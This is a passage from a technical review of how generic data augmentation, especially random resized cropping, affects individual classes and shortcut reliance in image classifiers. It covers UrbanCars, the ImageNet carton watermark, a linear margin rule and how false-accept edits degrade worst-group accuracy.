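Most of the edits described so far target a particular cue or a rare group. Image models usually also train with generic augmentation, such as random crops and flips. Developers rely on it because it raises average accuracy, although it helps little on new domains when there are few training domains. Accuracy on individual classes can fall sharply even when the average rises.

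### Random resized cropping

The most widely used generic augmentation for images is random resized cropping. Each time a photograph comes up in training, a program randomly picks a scale s, the share of the picture's area to keep, and an aspect ratio r between 3/4 and 4/3. From a picture of width W and height H, it cuts out a rectangle at a random position, with

width = √(s · W · H · r)  and  height = √(s · W · H / r)

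It then resizes the rectangle to the size the network expects, often 224 by 224 pixels, and keeps the original label.

The smallest allowed value of s sets the strength of the augmentation, and a minimum of 1 means no cropping. At the usual minimum of 0.08, s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.08 and 1. The average crop keeps 54% of the picture, but about 18% of crops keep less than a quarter. From a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels, the smallest square crop is about 126 pixels wide.

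In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that random resized cropping raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.5% without augmentation to 70.1%. Shifting the images by up to 30% instead gave 69.1%, so most of the gain comes from showing objects in different positions rather than at different sizes.

### Classes that lose accuracy

On average, 12.3% of the classes in Bouchacourt and colleagues' experiment did worse with random resized cropping than without it. That figure includes even tiny drops, and each class has only 50 validation images, so some of the drops are probably due to chance. Other classes lost accuracy consistently, by as much as 22 points.

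Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, lowered the minimum crop size from 100% to 8% and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became tighter, but accuracy on academic gowns fell from 62% to 40%, and on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. That share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

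The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer to recognize species in the iNaturalist dataset. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had included random crops. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is unrelated to image content, also helped some classes and hurt others.

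Balestriero and colleagues suspected that the same crop preserves the label for some classes but not for others. In their tests, trained networks could recognize some classes from 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognize once about half the image was gone. They tried to fix this by not cropping the classes that lost accuracy, but accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before.

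### Cars and wheels

In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found that when one class loses accuracy, the cause often lies in another class. For example, a tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". The model learns to call such pictures cars, so it misclassifies photographs of wheels.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cars and 1,000 of wheels. In one pass through the data, strong cropping produces 100 close-ups of spokes from the cars and 200 from the wheels. Two-thirds of these close-ups are labeled "wheel", so "wheel" is the model's best prediction for them. If the developer stops cropping the wheels, perhaps only 50 wheel pictures are still close-ups. Then 100 of the 150 close-ups are labeled "car", and the best prediction becomes "car". Cropping the cars less works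 better. If only 20 car crops are close-ups, 200 of the 220 close-ups are labeled "wheel".

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore counted each class's false positives (pictures of other things that the model assigned to the class) and false negatives (pictures of the class that it missed). They selected up to 50 classes whose false positives had grown most under strong cropping. For each, they chose the minimum crop size that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined. All other classes kept the usual minimum of 8%.

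| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (minimum 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (minimum 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 10 error-absorbing classes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Adjusted for 50 error-absorbing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

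Removing cropping from the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. Adjusting augmentation for the classes they were mistaken for instead raised their accuracy by 2.4 points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 2.5%, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. With a vision transformer, adjusting augmentation for just 10 classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

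The remedy recovers less than half of the accuracy gain that mild cropping would give the harmed classes. The gain might also be smaller on new images, because the same validation images were used to choose the crop settings and to measure the reported accuracy. Any rule that crops some classes more than others also makes the amount of cropping depend on the label, so a model can learn to use the tightness of a crop as a cue for the class.

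The best augmentation strength also depends on how long a model trains. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) varied the distribution of crop sizes and found that stronger cropping worked best in longer training runs. A developer with a short run may therefore be able to crop less without losing average accuracy, which could also avoid harming some classes.

### How much of the loss is real

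Many of the apparent errors are acceptable answers. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and many pictures show several objects. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the evaluation with labels that human annotators had reassessed, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any plausible label. They measured each class's drop in accuracy as its accuracy at its best crop setting minus its accuracy at the 8% minimum.

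| | Original labels | Several correct labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that lose more than 4 points | 83 | 37 |
| Average loss of the 50 classes hit hardest under the original labels | 5% | 1% |

Stronger cropping did not reduce the model's ability to recognize barn spiders, which had seemed to be one of the worst-affected classes. Under the original labels, accuracy on this class fell from 63% to 47% as the minimum crop size dropped from 70% to 8%. When images could have more than one correct label, the 8% minimum gave the best result.

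The fall from 5% to 1% somewhat overstates the correction, because it is measured on the 50 classes that looked worst under the old labels, not those that look worst under the new ones. Some classes still lost up to 11 points. Kirichenko and colleagues also sorted the confusions that strong cropping worsened among the most affected classes. About 16% were between practically identical classes, and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and cap. Another 53% were between similar but distinct things, such as a violin and a cello, and 10% were between unrelated things that look alike up close, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

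### Other datasets and augmentations

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found similar differences between classes on three datasets of small images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when cropping removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when cropping removed only 10%, and was near zero at 43%. These drops are larger than those on ImageNet partly because every training picture lost the same share, whereas random resized cropping leaves some pictures nearly complete.

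They report that a vision transformer was more robust than convolutional networks or responded differently. This fits the lower share that Balestriero and colleagues found for transformers. But in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, cropping hurt a similar set of classes in both types of network, so changing the architecture is not a dependable remedy.

Other augmentations also have uneven effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random color changes often affected pairs of classes that differ in color or texture. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, could increase confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines Mixup and similar methods and looks for augmentations that minimize the differences between classes.

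Extra copies of rare examples may not help either. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reduced eight pet breeds to 20 or 50 training pictures each, then added 500 flipped, rotated, recolored or blurred copies per breed. The accuracy gap between common and rare breeds grew from 12.8 to 14.8 points. This is weak evidence of harm, because there were only three runs, their results varied considerably, and the baseline already used random crops, flips and color changes. But there was no sign that more copies of the same few pictures make up for missing variety.

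*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) changes how much each class counts in training and leaves the augmentation as it is. After each pass through the data, the method multiplies each class's weight by e^(−τ · accuracy), where τ sets the speed of adjustment, and then rescales the weights, so classes with low accuracy gain influence. The method also sets a lower limit so that no class loses all its weight, because without one, the emphasis in training kept shifting from one worst class to the next.

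On CIFAR-100, this raised average accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 53.6% to 56.4%. On ImageNet, the worst tenth gained only 0.8 points, and overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Jiang and colleagues also found that cropping narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3.0 points with ordinary training on ImageNet, although it widened the range slightly on four smaller datasets.

### When cropping strengthens a shortcut

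A crop can also remove the core feature and leave the spurious one. Suppose 10% of the crops from the thousand bird photographs miss the bird and show only water or land. A rule that uses only the bird is right half the time on those crops, so its accuracy in training falls from 90% to 86%. The background rule is still right 95% of the time, so its advantage grows from 5 points to 9.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that crops have a similar effect on shape, because they often cut off part of an object's outline but leave plenty of its texture. They trained four networks with either random crops or center crops, then tested them on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. For a ResNet-50, random crops raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6% but lowered shape bias from 28.4% to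 19.5%. The network named the shape less often (11.7% of images instead of 16.3%) and the texture more often (48.4% instead of 41.1%). Shape bias also fell in the other three networks.

Other generic augmentations had the opposite effect. The table shows what happened as Hermann and colleagues added changes one after another.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
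|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Plus color distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Plus a minimum crop size of 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Plus more frequent augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Color distortion, blur and noise brought most of the improvement on sketches and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.7 points. Weakening the crops lowered accuracy on ordinary images by another 2.4 points and raised it on sketches by just 1.1. A higher shape bias alone would not justify that further loss on ordinary images.

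In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) searched for cues that augmentation strengthens, without choosing candidate cues in advance. They trained many ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of an animal dataset, with and without random crops and flips, and estimated how much each training picture influenced each prediction. They then looked for groups of test pictures whose predictions depended on different training pictures under the two methods. One group consisted of spiders on webs, and another of salamanders with yellow polka dots.

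The researchers added these cues to other pictures to test whether the networks used them. A faint spider web raised the predicted probability of "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points with augmentation (the paper gives different figures in different places) and by 1 point without it. Polka dots raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 without. The web is the clearer example of a shortcut, because the dots are part of the salamander's skin. The networks probably learned to use the web because some crops of spider photographs contain little else.

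*Corner Cases* (2025) suggests that stronger augmentation has the same weakness. It compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation to one trained with a combination of four methods, including mixup and CutMix. On a test that varied the size and position of objects, augmentation raised accuracy in three groups of images but lowered it in the fourth, whatever the object's size. The paper suggests that standard augmentation may emphasize spurious features because it does not account for them.

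Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and false negatives for each class. This would reveal when a model mistakes wheels for cars, but it could easily miss a model's reliance on spider webs, because validation pictures of spiders often contain webs too. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, augmentation made the networks more sensitive to webs while raising average test accuracy from 81% to 89%.

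## When removing one shortcut increases reliance on another

Random crops unintentionally made networks more sensitive to spider webs. A remedy aimed at one known shortcut can similarly increase a network's reliance on a second shortcut in the data. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

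Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so Li and colleagues built a dataset with two, called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background scene and another object on the right. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the object a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither does in 0.25%, which is 10 of the 4,000 training pictures in each class.

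Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects images where both cues mislead, so it can hide a trade-off between them. Li and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy when only the background, only the object, or both are mismatched. They compared each result with accuracy on data that has the same mix as the training set.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy, training mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
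|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Subsampling, groups defined by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
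| Subsampling, groups defined by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, groups defined by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer ensemble (described below) | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing by a single cue had the largest side effects. Subsampling by object eliminated the object gap but made the background gap almost four times as large. It also kept only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures, so the network had fewer examples of what the cars look like. Balancing by both cues avoided the trade-off but left 10 pictures in each of eight groups, and accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%.

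The two JTT rows differ because the network learns the shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT learns from its first model's errors, so the shortcut it corrects depends on when that model stops training.

Li and colleagues count any widening of a gap as amplification, and some of the cases are minor. For example, Chang and colleagues' edits widened the background gap by only 0.7 points while removing the object gap and shrinking the combined gap by about 50 points.

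### A watermark on cardboard boxes

The same paper describes a shortcut that was already in ImageNet rather than added deliberately. Many training pictures in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the validation pictures of cartons has one. To test whether models use the watermark, Li and colleagues put a transparent one on every validation picture, creating ImageNet-W. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

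Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized images to reduce its use of texture. Adding the watermark raised this model's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard ResNet-50. Li and colleagues suggest that style transfer leaves the watermark in place and may even make it more prominent. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the 12-point difference comes from six pictures. Over all classes, the watermark reduced the stylized model's accuracy by 17.3 points and the standard model's by 26.7, although the stylized model started from a lower accuracy.

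Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. One vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images lost less accuracy on artistic renditions than a standard one (19.8 points instead of 50.4), but its background gap was larger (10.4 points instead of 5.4). The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points when the model was used without further training. CLIP's training images probably contained the same cue, since Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

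### A last layer for each edit

If the types of shortcut are known, a developer can prepare an edit for each. But edits may interfere with one another, as style transfer seems to do with the watermark. Li and colleagues' last-layer ensemble keeps them apart. A shared network computes the features, and a separate last layer learns from each type of edited image, with one more for unedited images. A further classifier learns to recognize the type of edit, d. For a new image x, the ensemble weights the scores of the last layers accordingly:

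score(x) = Σ P(d | x) · score from last layer d

An image that resembles a painting, for instance, gets most of its score from the layer trained on stylized images. If the shared network is also being trained, the method prevents the edit classifier from changing the network's features, since those changes could encode the shortcuts.

The table compares the ensemble to training with one type of edit. Only the last layers were trained. The last column uses Xiao and colleagues' test, which replaces backgrounds from an object's own class with random ones.

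| Edits in training | Points lost to the watermark | Points gained on cartons | Points lost on stylized images | Points lost with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Style | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, last-layer ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

A single last layer trained on all three kinds of edit lost 6.7 points to the watermark, so most of that improvement came from including watermark edits in training. The ensemble's separate layers helped more with style, where the single layer lost 66.8 points. The ensemble also depends on recognizing which kind of edit an image has. When Li and colleagues averaged the layers instead, the loss from the watermark rose to 17.8 points.

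### The additive margin rule

Alavi's linear model, which earlier gave the bird a weight of 2.2 and the background 2.9, explains how a remedy can help overall and still harm a group. Alavi calls such a weight, the log-odds that a feature points to the right label, the feature's salience. Suppose that the features are independent of one another once the label is known, and that every training example has been edited so that the covered shortcuts are random. For examples whose core feature points to the right label, the margin is

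margin = core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that match the label − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that contradict it

The model classifies a group correctly exactly when this number is positive.

If a core feature is right 90% of the time and two shortcuts are right 80% and 95% of the time, their saliences are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94, respectively.

| Shortcuts that contradict the label | No edits | Weaker one randomized | Stronger one randomized | Both randomized |
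|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Weaker only | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Stronger only | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

When only the stronger shortcut misleads, the core feature and the weaker shortcut together outweigh it by 0.64. Randomizing the weaker shortcut lowers this margin by 1.39 to −0.75, so the model gets the group wrong. The worst group's margin rises from −2.13 to −0.75, but the model still gets that group wrong because the margin remains negative. Measured by accuracy alone, one more group fails and no group improves.

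In general, randomizing a shortcut makes the model fail on a group if the shortcut matches the label in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. This can't happen to the worst group, because every shortcut not yet randomized lowers its margin. Randomizing one removes a negative term from that margin, so worst-group accuracy never falls as augmentation covers more shortcuts.

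Augmentation also doesn't have to cover every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. In the example, randomizing only the stronger shortcut is enough, because the core feature's salience is 2.20 and the remaining shortcut's is 1.39. Randomizing the most salient shortcuts first meets this condition with the fewest edits.

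### More reliance or less support

"Increased reliance" often refers to two different claims: that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut, or that it relies on that shortcut as much as before but has lost the help the removed one happened to provide. In the example, randomizing the weaker shortcut leaves the stronger one's weight unchanged at 2.94, so only the second claim is true.

Either change would widen the gaps measured on UrbanCars, so those gaps can't show which one occurred. A more direct test is to alter only the remaining shortcut in a picture and measure how much the model's score shifts. If the score shifts more after the remedy than before, the model's reliance on that shortcut has increased.

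In other linear models, removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies models with more features than training examples, where many combinations of weights fit the data perfectly. The analysis assumes that training finds the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that in the only training example, a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for each feature. If a developer deletes one spurious feature, the other two features need weights of 1, so a one-unit change in the remaining spurious feature moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3.

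Alavi finds an intermediate result for noiseless data, where the core and the uncovered shortcuts always match the label in training. With all weights rescaled to a total length of 1, covering the first of three shortcuts raised the weight on the second from 0.467 to 0.548. The core's weight rose by the same factor, about 1.17, so the balance between core and shortcut stayed the same. A group that fails in this setting still fails because it has lost support.

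### What removing a feature costs

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the core features determine the answer exactly. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + α·z₂, so s adds no information to the two core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the model can't learn the weight of z₂ from it. Without s, the model gives z₂ a weight of zero. With s, it splits the weight evenly between z₁ and s, and because s contains z₂, the model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so keeping s reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it outside that range.

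The relationship between a spurious feature and the target provably does not determine whether removing the feature helps or hurts. Even when the two are independent in both training and test data, removal can do either, depending on how the core features vary.

In an experiment with 1,000 labeled photographs of celebrities, Khani and Liang trained a small network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature, supplied as a separate input, was whether the person wore earrings.

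| Person wears | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy on the worst group rose by almost 26 points. Accuracy fell most for people who wore both items, because the earrings had predicted the right answer for them. Average accuracy also fell slightly on pairs of digits (from 92.7% to 92.1%) and on toxic comments (from 90.1% to 89.0%). More training data narrowed the difference on the digits.

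Self-training recovered much of the loss on the photographs. The model with the earrings feature labeled 50,000 unlabeled photographs, and a model without the feature then learned from those labels and the original ones. Average accuracy rose to 83.2%, while accuracy on people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. Self-training helped less on toxic comments, partly because some of the human labels were biased.

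Khani and Liang also tested whether removing one feature makes another more harmful. When the model had both hair color and earrings as inputs, setting the earrings feature to its most misleading value lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. Without hair color, the loss was 16.8 points. The 1.4-point difference is small, and like the gaps on UrbanCars, it could come from the model relying more on earrings or from losing the support of hair color.

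### Tests with exact edits

Alavi tested the margin rule on images assembled from separate layers, so a program could change one cue without changing the rest of the image. The first set was a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. After standard training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%.

Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. With both randomized, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%. As the theory predicts, the worst group gained more from randomizing the background, the more salient cue. In a comparison of six pretrained networks,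 the largest, a version of CLIP, reached 85.4% after standard training and 99.3% with both cues randomized, so greater scale reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A harder test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time, while the animal itself supported an accuracy of only about 73%. Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and 0.0% on the worst group. Augmentation that covered every cue except the tint raised worst-group accuracy to 20.5%, and covering all four raised it to 70.9%. Partial coverage was not enough because each cue has a salience of 2.9 and the animal about 1.0, so even one uncovered cue outweighs the animal. However, full coverage reduced accuracy to 73.0% on data that kept the correlations.

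Alavi measured 512 changes in group accuracy as coverage grew. About 72% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those had the predicted sign. Of the significant drops, 95% occurred where the newly covered shortcut had matched the label, which is fairly direct evidence for lost support. The summed effects of flipping shortcuts one at a time also predicted accuracy almost perfectly when several were flipped at once.

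When augmentation covered four of eight planted shortcuts, the network still relied on the other four. On groups where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy dropped significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and rose in none. In the remaining four groups, only one shortcut was misleading, and the other three uncovered ones could still outweigh it. Covering all eight raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 68.6%.

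### Exact edits compared with group labels

On datasets where exact edits were possible, they also did better than methods that use group labels. JTT uses group labels only to choose when to stop training.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% |
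| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% |

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists only 75.2% for group DRO and 55.8% for JTT on UrbanCars, so weak baselines don't explain the lead that edits have there. On ordinary Waterbirds, where DFR already works well against the one planted shortcut, the lead is only 1.8 points. Edits have a larger advantage with two shortcuts because they can create pictures in which both cues mislead, while rebalancing has to reuse the few that exist.

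JTT reduced the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2 but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4, the same trade-off that Li and colleagues had observed on UrbanCars. An ordinary network trained with exact edits kept every gap to about 2 points or less. Separate last layers are therefore unnecessary if the edits do not interfere with one another.

The comparison favors edits in one respect, because all three datasets consist of pasted layers, which can be swapped more cleanly than a person's sex in a photograph. On CelebA, where no exact edits exist, DFR reached 89.9%, and edits made by an image generator did no better than standard training.

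Removing shortcuts from a model's features, rather than editing its training images, has lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on fixed CLIP features and got a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. It fell to between 3.2% and 11.3% with three methods that remove the feature directions corresponding to likely shortcuts proposed by a language model. When they gave two of the methods the true shortcuts, background and object, worst-group accuracy was still only 17.7% and 21.0%.

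Mertia and colleagues think this probably happens because the two shortcut directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other and the classifier then relies on what remains. They did not test this explanation separately. Average accuracy also fell from 81.2% to 67.9% and 76.6% when the true shortcuts were named, so the methods probably removed information about the cars too.

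The paper's own method finds pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP represents as very similar and learns to separate them, so nobody has to name a shortcut. Among the pairs it selected, 94.8% shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2%.

### Using every rewrite at once

The cue an edit should target is harder to identify in text. Alavi trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. A language model rewrote training pairs in 12 ways meant to preserve the label, such as adding negation, changing names or lengthening the hypothesis. With equal amounts of additional training, BERT scored 64.7% on HANS with all 12 kinds of rewrite. Three procedures that tried to select the most useful rewrites scored 62.3% to 62.8%, and standard training scored 59.0%.

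The lead over the selection procedures is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that selection did not help. One procedure added rewrites in stages. The first kind it selected, longer hypotheses, lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy recovered only as it added other kinds.

Even twelve kinds of rewrite did not give full coverage. A method designed with prior knowledge of the word-overlap cues in HANS scored 69.8%. Although one instruction was to increase word overlap, at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had the pattern that makes HANS difficult, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it.

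### Where the linear model stops

The margin rule assumes that every training example is edited. If some are not, the covered shortcuts keep some weight. When Alavi edited half of the examples in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted drops occurred.

The rule also applies to groups in which the core feature indicates the right label. On the cat and dog images, covering more shortcuts should not have affected groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, but those groups lost 8.5 points. Some of the animals were hard to recognize, and the model had been using the remaining shortcuts to classify them correctly.

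A further assumption is that the features already exist and training only sets their weights, whereas a deep network also has to learn the features. After standard training on the cats and dogs, retraining only the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The first network had hardly learned to recognize the animals, so a new last layer had little to use.

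Finally, the model assumes that shortcuts are independent and that an edit leaves the other cues unchanged. UrbanCars meets the first assumption by design, but natural photographs often don't. For example, a beach scene usually has both sand and bright light. Style transfer may violate the second assumption if it makes a watermark easier to see. Reliance on the watermark could then actually increase, which the margin rule can't predict.

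## Faulty edits and the new cues they introduce

The margin rule assumes that every edit works as intended. In practice, an edit can change the core feature while the example keeps its old label, as when a request for a new background also turns a duck into a sparrow. An edit can also fail to change the shortcut, or leave a trace, such as odd wording, that itself predicts the label.

### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

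A false accept is an edited example that passes the validator although its label is wrong. Alavi adds false accepts to the linear model by flipping the core feature in a random fraction δ of the training examples and leaving the label and the uncovered shortcuts alone. If the core feature points to the right label with probability p in correct examples, it does so in the training set with probability

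p · (1 − δ) + (1 − p) · δ

The core feature now looks less reliable, so it gets less weight, while the uncovered shortcuts keep theirs. The model still classifies every group correctly as long as δ stays below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here R is the sum of the saliences of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ, the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, converts that sum back into a probability. If only one shortcut is uncovered, σ(R) is how often that shortcut matches the label.

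Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and the edits miss one shortcut that is right 80% of the time. The tolerance is (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.8, or 12.5%. At that rate, the core feature looks only as reliable as the shortcut. If the edits cover every shortcut, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5 and the tolerance rises to 50%. If they also miss a second shortcut that is right 60% of the time, the tolerance falls to 5.4%. A developer whose edits cover fewer shortcuts therefore needs a better validator.

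In Alavi's simulations, the actual limit was within one percentage point of the formula's value when every training example was edited. Editing only half of them lowered the limit because the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight. With three of five shortcuts covered, the limit fell from 24% of the edits to 6%.

### Why a single false accept can be fatal

The outcome is worse if the core feature and the shortcuts that the edits leave unchanged match the label in every correct example, and training continues until the model fits every training example. Suppose the edits randomize the background but not a watermark that originally appears on all waterbird pictures and no others. In one picture, the editor replaces the waterbird with a landbird by mistake, but the watermark and the label "waterbird" remain. A linear model that ignores the background can fit this picture only by giving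 the watermark more weight than the bird. It will then misclassify every picture where the watermark and the bird indicate different labels.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept cut worst-group accuracy from 100% to 0% after 873 training steps, as soon as the model fitted it. With an L2 penalty on large weights, the model could leave the false accept unfitted, and with a strong penalty it tolerated as many as 30. The result also depends on the watermark being perfectly reliable in training, because a single correct picture with a misleading watermark restores some weight to the bird.

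### False accepts in photographs

Alavi tested this on the watermarked version of Waterbirds, creating false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the original label.

| False accepts among edits | Worst-group accuracy, background randomized | Worst-group accuracy, background and watermark randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
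| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 78.9% |

With only the background randomized, 5% false accepts brought the model's score below the 66.5% reached by standard training without any edits. On test pictures with a swapped bird, the share that the model classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%. With both cues randomized, 5% false accepts lowered the score by only 1.4 points. But at 20%, that model labeled every picture a landbird, so its score of 78.9% is just the share of landbirds in each group.

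Before the experiment, Alavi predicted tolerances of 10% and 50%. These were too high because the formula assumes classes of equal size, but only 21% of these birds are waterbirds. A corrected formula gives about 3% and 21%, which fits the table, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results.

The training method also mattered. With only the background randomized and 5% false accepts, training until the network fitted every example lowered worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 47.2%. A consistency penalty, which discourages the model from predicting different labels for an original and its edit, also hurt accuracy. If the edit has replaced the bird, this penalty rewards the model for ignoring birds. With both cues randomized and 10% false accepts, the model scored 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

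False accepts did less damage on the small pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues. When all four cues were randomized, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% to 69.3% at 5% false accepts and to 54.7% at 30%. The linear model therefore seems to predict correctly that false accepts do harm and that full coverage helps, but it predicts poorly how fast a deep network fails.

Edits can also be slightly inaccurate without making the label wrong. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, train on pairs of examples that should receive the same prediction and prove a form of robustness even when the pairs are noisy. According to Alavi, their robustness bound covers noise in the counterfactual's features, such as a slightly blurred bird, whereas a false accept shows the wrong bird.

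### Catching false accepts with an audit

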